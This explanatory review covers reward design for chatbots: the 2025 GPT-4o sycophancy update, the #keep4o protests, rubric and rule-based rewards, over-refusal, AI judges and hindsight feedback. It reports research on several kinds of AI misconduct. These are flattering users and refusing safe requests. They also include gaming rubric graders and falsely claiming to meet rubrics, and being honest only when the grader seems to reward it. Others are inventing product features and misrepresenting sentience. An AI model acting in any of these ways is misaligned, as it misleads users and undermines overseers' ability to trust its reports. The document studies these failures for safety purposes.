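Users can see when a model refuses a request. The best-documented case of a less visible failure in a released product is the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

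OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, published on 2 May, identifies that feedback as a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The update also included changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers.

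This is evidence against thumbs data more than against human feedback in general. OpenAI did not describe the primary signal, which may have relied partly on people's comparisons of answers. It also did not publish a test of the update without the thumbs signal, so it is not known how much that signal contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good. The company had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model while others kept the old one. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that people liked the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the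 update despite the testers' unease because users seemed to like it.

The problem became clear within about three days of the first release, so people did not need long use to notice it. The biggest change between the test and the launch was the number of users, which OpenAI put at 500 million a week.

A larger audience helps reveal the worst failures if they are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model dangerously encourages a user in one conversation in 10,000. A test with 5,000 conversations has a 61 percent chance of containing no such case, while 500 million conversations would contain about 50,000. Users can also post the worst examples publicly, where people who were not being flattered can judge them. Even a few such cases in the test would hardly change the average of thumbs ratings or votes, because each one counts no more than a mild annoyance.

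The flattery may instead have been common and mild, and the people in the test may have enjoyed it. A bigger test would then have confirmed that people liked the update. OpenAI did not release the size of the test or the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

OpenAI's changes mostly made it less dependent on user approval. It added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try models early. For the ratings themselves, OpenAI said in its first account that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which would correct the problem only if users find flattery less satisfying over time.

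### When GPT-4o disappeared

Three months later, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted in a blog post that the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5. Many users demanded GPT-4o back. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore it for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again.

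In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o during those days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, while 13 percent described depending on it for work. One person complained that GPT-5 ignored users' emotions, then wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter".

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the hashtag until March 2026, collected 61,846 posts, and used an AI model to sort them by content. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent mentioned its style or the quality of its replies, and 29 percent mentioned users' rights (a post could give two reasons).

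In Kano's terms, these users had come to expect warmth and missed it when it was gone. This complicates the idea that safety properties are special because people notice them only when they are missing. Users protested within hours because the loss of warmth was obvious in almost every reply. They probably wouldn't protest an update that made a chatbot slightly too confident about obscure facts.

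The protesters may not have wanted flattery, because OpenAI had withdrawn the April update more than three months earlier and they were asking for a different version of GPT-4o. Many were also angry about losing a choice they were paying for, and that anger can't be separated from a preference for GPT-4o's manner on the basis of their posts.

The protest also came from few people. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that posted about ten times each on average. Users who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag.

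When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good on 13 February 2026, it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. The share was probably higher among people who could select it, because GPT-4o had returned only for paying users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were by then building their own substitutes.

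OpenAI said that the complaints directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which improved the personality and added controls for warmth. OpenAI therefore restored a quality that users could easily see and name, although its most committed defenders were a tiny share of users.

### What longer records might show

Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction assumes that people eventually tire of flattery or see through it. In a three-week study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to have no chatbot.

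Throughout the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better after conversations and found them more helpful than people in the other two chatbot groups did. They also felt more understood, and that feeling grew over time even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval. Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral chatbot and show that approval raises ratings even when the alternative is an impartial reply.

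In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging version more often praised its advice as objective.

Long-term satisfaction would therefore have favoured flattery in this study, at least for three weeks. By the end, the sycophantic group was also less satisfied than the neutral group with real-life social interactions, at 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, the measure was exploratory, and the two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people. If the difference is real, it is a drawback that measuring satisfaction with the chatbot would not reveal.

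The study did not measure retention, because participants had agreed to return every other day. Participants also did not learn during the conversations that the chatbot would have supported them whatever they said. Users who discover this on their own seem to disagree about whether it matters. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concern in 9.46 percent of them, positive feelings in 9.96 percent and a loss of trust in 1.29 percent. These figures would exclude people who stopped using ChatGPT without posting about it and people who never noticed the flattery.

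Time spent with a chatbot is an even worse guide to benefit than satisfaction. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed conversations from people whose chatbot use had become entangled with delusions. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations, but a developer who rewarded long conversations would also reward any behaviour that tended to occur in them.

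Visible errors may drive people away. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which about 45 percent of long-term abandonments came after a single failure to make progress, and 90 percent after three or fewer. Ratings can miss such departures because few users give them. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed the logs of Asta, a research assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers. Users gave a thumbs up or down to fewer than 2 percent of its reports, and these ratings were a weaker predictor of whether users returned than clicks on links to the cited papers.

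Retention may therefore capture failures that few people bother to rate, but users easily notice when a chatbot gets stuck. Neither study shows what happens when a user learns weeks later that a fluent summary was wrong. In a two-week trial with eight participants, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) collected second ratings of 71 conversations an average of 44 hours after the first. Some participants changed their ratings after running the code or cooking the recipe a chatbot had given them. The trial was too small to show how often this happens or whether it affects later use.

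The effect of repeated errors on trust is also unclear. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) tested chatbots that correct their own mistakes, but each participant had only one conversation, with one chatbot mistake. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a correction still protects a chatbot's credibility after several mistakes.

To find out whether users abandon a chatbot that misleads them, a developer would have to identify wrong answers independently, find out which users later learned the truth, and compare them with users who received similar errors but never learned the truth. This comparison would suit calibration and invented facts, but it would work less well for flattery, which users may never discover. Even a complete record of users would omit the people protected by refusals of harmful requests.

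## Trials of rubrics and separate safety scores

A developer who suspects that users will not reward a property can score it directly, usually with a rubric. Someone writes a list of criteria for a prompt, a person or a language model checks an answer against each one, and a formula combines the results into a reward for training.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the most common formula, a weighted average:

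reward = Σ (weight × result) / Σ weights

The result is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a doctor should give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Recommending a safe dose earns 5 of the 22 points available. An answer loses 1 point if it fails to mention the risk of correcting the acidity too quickly, and 2 points if it leaves out an optional comment on one of the patient's test results.

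When Gunjal and colleagues trained models with this formula, they replaced such numbers with standard weights, including 0.9 for a safety warning of this kind and 1.0 for an essential point. An answer that lacked only the warning would still get 83 percent of the marks.

### Sums and thresholds

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for a safety failure by doing well elsewhere. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a report, but the chatbot cannot open the file. One reply invents a plausible summary with neat headings. The other admits the problem and politely asks the user to paste in the text. This table scores both replies with invented weights:

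| Criterion | Weight | Invented summary | Honest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes nothing up | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Provides a summary | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Has clear headings | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Is friendly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Same sum, with honesty as a threshold | | 0 | 5 |

With a threshold, an answer that makes something up scores 0 whatever else it offers. Raising the weight for honesty from 4 to 7 would also put the honest reply ahead, by 8 points to 6. Nothing can offset a criterion that weighs more than all the others together, but adding criteria can easily remove this protection. If someone later added two style criteria worth 2 points each, an invented summary that met both would lead by 10 to 8.

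Thresholds suit must-be qualities because users' satisfaction levels off once such a quality is good enough, so scoring it pass or fail loses little information that matters to them. Pass-fail scoring also reflects that tidy formatting doesn't make a fabricated summary useful.

Thresholds have drawbacks, though. If all of a model's answers fail the threshold, they all score 0, and the scores don't show which came closest. A grader that wrongly fails a good answer also removes its entire reward, whereas the same mistake in a weighted sum would remove only a few points. Thresholds therefore need criteria that a grader can judge reliably. For the invented summary, the grader would need a log showing that the chatbot never opened the file, because the grader couldn't tell from the text alone.

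A threshold works well for made-up content. Refusals need two thresholds, one for dangerous help and one for refusing safe requests, because a model could meet the first by refusing everything. Thresholds suit calibration poorly because it is a matter of degree and shows only over many answers, so developers tend to use scoring rules for stated confidence instead.

### Scoring safety separately

Developers began to separate safety from helpfulness before rubrics became common. For the chatbot Sparrow (2022), DeepMind collected more than 14,000 conversations with human labels and trained a second reward model to detect broken rules. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for Llama 2 (2023), and used the safety score alone whenever it fell below a cut-off. Safe RLHF (2023) also kept the two kinds of rating apart, and maximised helpfulness subject to a limit on average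 harm. However, a few answers can be very harmful even when the average is within the limit.

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, which Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, are closer to a modern rubric. A written policy first sorts requests into ones to answer, ones to refuse briefly and ones to refuse with particular care, such as requests about self-harm. A language model then checks each answer against simple yes-or-no statements, for example that it refuses, that it criticises the user, or that it provides what the user asked for. The total reward is:

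total reward = helpfulness score + Σ (weight × probability that the statement is true)

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on ordinary preference ratings. On requests that called for refusal, this score did not separate ideal refusals from answers with disallowed content, so the statements had to make that distinction.

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four answers to each prompt. When the request should be refused, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals (judgmental or nonsensical, for example) and an answer with the disallowed content. They then chose weights that, as far as possible, made each better answer score at least 1 point higher than each worse one. For example, if the helpfulness model gave the disallowed answer 3 and the refusal 1 (invented scores), the rule-based part would have to favour the refusal by at least 3.

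This is still a sum, but its weights are large enough to outweigh the likely helpfulness scores. It therefore works much like a threshold, at least for answers that resemble the examples. When Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand, the models generally refused more safe requests, though larger weights could also make the models safer.

They compared the method with training for helpfulness alone and with adding safety ratings from experienced annotators who followed detailed guidelines. Members of the research team then judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

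| Safety training | Answers free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it is low if either is low. Rule-Based Rewards clearly beat the human ratings on F1, but their lead over the model with no safety training is within the margin of error.

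The F1 score also counts an unsafe answer and a needless refusal as equally bad. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the model trained with Rule-Based Rewards produced disallowed content about 4 percent of the time, and the model trained on human safety ratings did so 0.2 percent of the time. The difference was smaller on two other automatic checks, at 4 to 5 percent for the first model and about 1 percent for the second. A developer who considered disallowed content unacceptable might therefore prefer the model trained on human ratings, despite its lower F1 score.

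The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards* reports that OpenAI has nonetheless used the method in its safety training since the launch of GPT-4.

### When ratings gave refusals too much weight

The human ratings in this experiment had first produced a much worse model. It refused every safe request in the test, including requests to classify or discuss harmful material, and so received a perfect safety score.

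Mu and colleagues traced the problem to the answers that annotators had seen. Annotators rightly gave high ratings to refusals of dangerous requests. But only a third of the safe requests came with a bad refusal for them to mark down, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model learned to score a refusal of a safe request almost as highly as a helpful answer, even though safety ratings made up only 1 percent of its training data.

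Mu and colleagues fixed this by adding a refusal to the examples for every safe request. The model in the table includes this fix and still refused about 15 percent of safe requests.

So preference ratings can overvalue a safety property as well as undervalue it, even when the raters are careful. The problem is again missing mixed pairs, but here it is more damaging. The annotators may have disliked needless refusals, but they had no chance to record that dislike on most of the safe prompts.

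Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tackle the same error by scoring separate parts of a response. They argue that models often refuse ambiguous requests because they never seriously consider what the user might want. On harmful prompts, they reward a model's reasoning for exploring the harmful reading and its final answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, they reward only helpfulness.

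Keeping the rewards separate was important. When Kim and Kumar added them together and applied the total to the whole response, the harmful reasoning kept growing, spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to those prompts less helpful.

They tested each model on attempts to extract harmful content and on requests that sound dangerous but are not, then combined the two success rates:

| Training | Combined score |
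|---|---|
| One reward, for the final answer | 0.892 |
| Both rewards added together | 0.910 |
| Separate rewards for reasoning and answer | 0.930 |

The combined score is a quadratic mean, √((safety² + compliance²) / 2), which penalises an imbalance between safety and compliance less than an F1 score does. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, compared with 0 under F1. A model could also reach 0.930 with perfect safety and only 85 percent compliance. The improvement on this measure is modest, and it comes from one small model with 1.5 billion parameters. A developer would also have to hide the harmful reasoning from users.

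### Rubrics and overall quality

Most rubric training aims at good answers in general. Gunjal and colleagues tested their method on HealthBench, a 2025 collection of 5,000 medical conversations in which physicians wrote the grading criteria. They trained copies of a small Qwen model with different rewards and compared the results on 1,000 conversations that they had held back:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
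|---|---|
| AI judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| AI judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the judge either a rubric or a reference answer raised the score by about 8 points, and giving it a rubric based on a reference answer raised it by 12. Some of the benefit of rubrics therefore comes from the reference answers behind them. In these runs, the AI judge read the whole rubric and gave one score out of ten instead of adding up weights. This worked better overall than the explicit formula, but it left the judge to decide how much a safety failure mattered.

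Gunjal and colleagues found no effect in the test most relevant to safety. When they removed all the criteria about pitfalls, such as failing to warn about a dangerous treatment, the score stayed at 37.2 percent. They suggest this happened because language models are poor at predicting which mistakes to warn against. The test may also have been too insensitive to show an effect, because an average over many criteria hardly changes when a rare but serious error becomes slightly more common.

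Another reason for caution is that, in the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards during training and graded the final answers, so a model that had learned that grader's habits would score higher. This can't easily explain the whole improvement, because the same approach raised scores on multiple-choice science questions with known answers by up to 7 percent in relative terms.

### Learning to satisfy the grader

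In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how severe this problem can become. They trained a similar Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then had three much stronger models check the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and counted how many all three stronger models rejected.

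On medical questions, the stronger models rejected 39 percent of the new credits early in training and 65 percent by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63 to 75 percent. The model was increasingly learning to produce answers that only appeared to meet the criteria. With a better training grader, the figures stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not rise.

In about 17 percent of the cases where the grader wrongly gave credit, the answer made the required claim but left out a reason, contrast or qualification that the rubric also required. This matters for calibration because training may fail to reward a hedge even when the rubric requires one.

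Better grading also can't make up for criteria missing from a rubric. Even with the better grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original one. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less concise and less factually correct. Many criteria required only that an answer mention something. An answer that makes more claims has more chances to meet such criteria, and loses nothing for a false claim that no criterion covers. Mahmoud and colleagues support this explanation only with correlations, and all their judges were AI models.

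Rubric training can also produce dishonest answers. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly stated that its answers met the rubric when they lacked the explanation or derivation the user had asked for. Late in training, all eight of its answers to a prompt received full marks on 41 percent of prompts. The researchers regraded suspicious answers with instructions to ignore such statements and quote the text that met each criterion.

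*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out some criteria at random at every training step. As *RubricArmor* (2026) explains, the model then never trains on the same rubric twice. This could backfire for a must-be quality, because a response that lacks it could still get full marks when that criterion is left out. A developer could avoid that by dropping only the other criteria.

A harder problem is that high marks for honesty do not show why a model is honest. A model that does what its grader rewards and a model that does what its developer wants behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on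 thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. These are the shares that broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
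|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. A rubric with a strict honesty threshold might teach such a model to be honest wherever it expects to be checked. The same worry applies to reward models trained on human votes, since they are also graders. However, finished models go through safety training that these versions lacked, and the experiment deliberately forced a choice that may be rare in practice.

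### Criteria that reward agreement

Rubrics can also reward bad answers even when the grader applies them exactly as written. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who had found that human votes only weakly favour sycophancy, or inappropriate agreement, also tested whether well-meant rubrics could teach it. They asked Claude Opus to write criteria for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

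For each of 20 values, they trained one copy of a small Llama model on a rubric that emphasised the value and another on a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases on average, compared with 36.9 percent for the models trained on the opposites. The average gap was 2.95 percentage points. The models trained to emphasise the value had the higher rate for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

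A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.9 percent of cases. About two thirds of the gap therefore arose because the emphasised values increased sycophancy, and the rest because their opposites reduced it. The gap was only 0.3 points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500, so it may not have peaked when training stopped.

The effect is small compared with how much the model agreed inappropriately anyway, and the researchers chose the values to produce it, searching 3,602 for ones that made an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. Twenty values picked at random gave gaps in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric can teach sycophancy, but not how often real rubrics do.

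It also suggests that developers could score acknowledging a user's feelings separately from endorsing the user's beliefs, since "supportive" combines the two. For the user who plans to post fake reviews of a landlord, one criterion could reward sympathy about the mould, while any answer that doesn't object to the plan would fail a separate threshold. Unlike a human rater's vote for a single winner, a rubric can capture this distinction, provided its author thinks of it.

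### AI judges on refusals

Language models now apply most rubrics, and their judgments can differ from users'. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to choose the better answer in Chatbot Arena pairs that users had already voted on. The models were given a general instruction and no rubric. When one of the answers was an ethical refusal, GPT-4o chose it 31 percent of the time and Llama 27 percent, whereas users had chosen it only 8 percent of the time.

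Part of that difference arises because the AI judges declared far fewer ties. The table leaves ties out:

| Judge | Wins for ethical refusals | Wins for technical refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 14% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32% | 27% |

The AI judges penalised ethical refusals much less than users did, but they penalised technical refusals, where the model lacked information or ability, almost as much. After Pasch controlled for answer length and the type of competing answer, GPT-4o penalised technical refusals about as much as users did, and Llama penalised them more. Replacing users with AI judges would therefore do little to help a model that admits it doesn't know something.

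Pasch suggests that the judges favour ethical refusals because their own developers trained them to refuse. He did not separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. In his earlier analysis of the same votes, a moderation tool flagged only 30 percent of the prompts that received an ethical refusal, so the judges probably rewarded some over-refusal.

A rubric can specify which refusals a judge should reward. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, had small Qwen models judge pairs of answers from a standard safety test, with and without a rubric that defined a correct refusal and penalised refusals of safe requests. The rubric raised accuracy from 84 to 95 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 72 to 84 percent for one with 1.7 billion. Accuracy fell from 48 to 44 percent for the smallest model, which had 0.6 billion, so a judge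 needs some ability before a rubric helps.

On the two larger models, the rubric also helped more than letting the judge reason before deciding, although reasoning was better for most other kinds of question. Jayarao and colleagues' explanation is that safety depends on policy, which a judge can't work out by reasoning. But they wrote separate rubrics for each part of the test, so some of the improvement may come from telling the judge what the test counted as correct.

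### Whose preferences count

One objection to rubrics is that they replace users' preferences with the developer's. Pasch raises a version of this objection about AI judges, which apply values from training that outsiders cannot see or contest. If developers then train new models on those judgements, a narrow idea of responsible behaviour could reinforce itself while users grow more frustrated. He also accepts that refusals can protect people, such as children, even when users dislike being refused, and he declines to say whether the users or the judges are right.

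The usual reply is that users can't rate what they can't see, which is convincing for invented facts and false confidence. If a user votes for an answer that contains an invented birthday, a criterion against making up dates serves that user better than the vote does, unless the user would still choose the answer after learning the real date.

The reply doesn't work for refusing harmful requests, because the user sees the refusal. Overruling that user's rating requires the social standard, and a developer should defend the refusal on those grounds. Claiming to know the user's real wishes would be false and patronising. For flattery, a developer can appeal to either the social standard or the user's real wishes.

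Much of what a rubric contains has neither justification. For example, the simplified policy in Mu and colleagues' experiments says that a refusal to give criminal advice should include a brief apology, but developers can learn from people's ratings whether they want one. Rule-Based Rewards partly kept this division between rules and ratings by adding safety rules to a reward model that still learned from human preferences. A developer could go further by setting thresholds only for a few failures that users can't see or that harm other people, and using ratings to decide tone and style.

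Preference ratings also reflect developers' values. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, and that priority is hard to infer from a list of winning answers. A rubric at least puts its priorities in words, so outsiders could object to an instruction like "validate their views" if developers published their rubrics.

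## Trials of delayed feedback and rewards for calibration

A rubric covers only the failures that its author thought of and its grader can detect. Developers can instead expose hidden failures before raters judge an answer, by showing them what the answer led to or helping them check its facts. For calibration, developers can also bypass raters and score a model's stated confidence by whether its answer is correct.

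### Rating an answer after seeing the outcome

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared ratings of a shopping chatbot before and after the customer learned how a purchase had turned out. Each customer chooses among three products, such as televisions, and has a firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot has a table of each product's price and eight features, but the customer can't see the features and has to ask. The table sometimes leaves a feature unspecified, in which case the chatbot should say it doesn't know.

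Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model, simulated the customers. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy, and chose the store with the better service. It made this choice straight after the conversations for immediate feedback, or after learning whether its purchases met the requirement for hindsight feedback. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 choices for each task and used them to train small Llama models.

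They also scored how much each customer actually benefited. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that did not meet the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when another cost $1,438 would score 0.77. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Actual benefit |
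|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the small model itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of customers bought something unsuitable, because only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0. In one conversation, the model trained on immediate feedback told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when neither did. The model trained on hindsight feedback told the same customer that none of the three had it.

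Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots based on Llama 3 8B. Half used a version trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants rated the service as soon as they had decided what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
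|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings hardly differed, although one chatbot served its customers much worse. The same people lowered their ratings of that chatbot by more than a point on average after learning the facts. Their first ratings undervalued honesty compared with these informed ratings.

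The purchases were imaginary, and asking people to rate the service again may have encouraged some to change their answer. But the second request can't explain much of the drop, because people who used the other chatbot gave almost the same average rating both times.

The study tested the finished chatbots on people, but all the training feedback came from an AI. In a separate check, 30 people compared the two stores in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the AI every time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, because an AI that matched the majority only 75 percent of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 18 tries.

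### How far a simulation can replace a real outcome

The simulation can work without the chatbot's sales talk, so making a customer too optimistic doesn't increase the chatbot's reward. Errors in the simulation may produce wrong feedback, but they don't reward the chatbot for being persuasive. The result with the small model supports this argument, since its less accurate simulations reduced the benefit only from 0.18 to 0.12.

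The simulation was easy, though, because it only had to determine whether a product had a particular feature. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday and sends a card on the date it gives. A simulation can show that the card arrived on the wrong day only if the model running it has the correct date. Likewise, a model that wrongly classifies a drug as safe would simulate good results for the people who take it.

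Liang and colleagues also calculate how much raters can miss by not looking far enough ahead. If a rater sees N steps into the future, the difference in value between two outcomes can be off by at most:

error ≤ γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the limit is 9 with no lookahead and about 0.05 after 50 steps. Longer simulations therefore help, but the formula does not account for whether the simulated events are accurate.

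Users may miss part of a failure even after seeing the real outcome. In another conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had them. The customer got adjustable racks and so had no reason to complain.

Training on shopping also changed the model's behaviour on other tasks. On tests for made-up content, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight feedback and fell to 0.43 with immediate feedback. The model refused 71 percent of requests for private email addresses, up from 62 percent before training. A measure of how much its answers shifted with the user's preferences barely improved, from 0.685 to 0.667.

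The improvement on private addresses is encouraging, but delayed feedback could make ratings of other refusals worse. Someone who gets help tracking a former partner's phone may be even more satisfied after the tracking works. They would correct their rating in hindsight only if they also saw what happened to the former partner and cared about it.

### Helping raters check facts

Raters could catch a false statement by checking it, without waiting to see what happens when someone acts on it. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers planted one to three errors, such as wrong names or dates, in one of two long answers. Leaving out ties, three annotators preferred the answer without them about 77 percent of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of 1.2. The errors therefore affected the annotators' choices, but they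 still chose the answer with the errors about a quarter of the time.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which kinds of help make raters better at spotting errors. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict with a confidence level. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The main comparison used 280 sentences from Gemini's answers that the fact-checker had judged with low confidence. On these sentences, raters working alone were more accurate than the fact-checker.

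Only search results with selected quotations clearly improved raters' overall accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the fact-checker's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were right at least 84 percent of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

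The benefit also disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool were 82.7 percent accurate on the full set of 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1 percent. Search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the verdict and confidence level made them less accurate. Practice may therefore improve raters' accuracy more than an assistant does, at least on a narrow task they repeat many times.

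Jain and colleagues asked raters whether sentences were accurate, not which of two answers they preferred. Older evidence suggests that finding more faults does change ratings. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), raters who saw AI-written criticisms found faults in 78 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for raters who saw none. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9. Minor faults increased the most, so some of the lower ratings may reflect small flaws rather than serious errors.

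*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) comes closer to measuring a change in preferences. It relabelled pairs of answers that people had already verified. On pairs with a fairly clear winner, people without AI tools matched the verified choice 81 percent of the time. A process that combined human curation, a language model and retrieved examples matched it 93 percent of the time, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least 12 percent of these pairs. But the verified choices appear to come from a similar combination of people and AI, which would favour the second method.

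An assistant can also make raters worse at catching its mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including questions about facts, deception and unsafe actions. In one condition, raters saw up to three possible answers from an AI model, with a reason for each. On questions the model got wrong on its own, the majority of three raters was right 20.6 percent of the time with this help and 36.7 percent without it.

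Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. On a set of tests about lying, when the model's top answer was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time. The model's reasons for the wrong answer may have been more convincing. The raters were not following its ranking, because they didn't know which answer it ranked highest.

Raters who had help were also less likely to recognise detailed plans for unsafe actions. Their accuracy on these plans was 89.7 percent without help, 81.2 percent with the list of answers, and 84.9 percent with an assistant that split the task into parts. These comparisons are observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed. Still, a developer who uses an assistant to improve ratings of refusals should check that it doesn't make dangerous answers look safe.

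Fact-checking tools work best on invented facts, which violate honesty if the model knows it is making them up. They can also show a rater whether a particular hedge was justified, but not whether the model is well calibrated overall. In the earlier worked example, the excess score for a confident style fell by less than half even when raters noticed every error.

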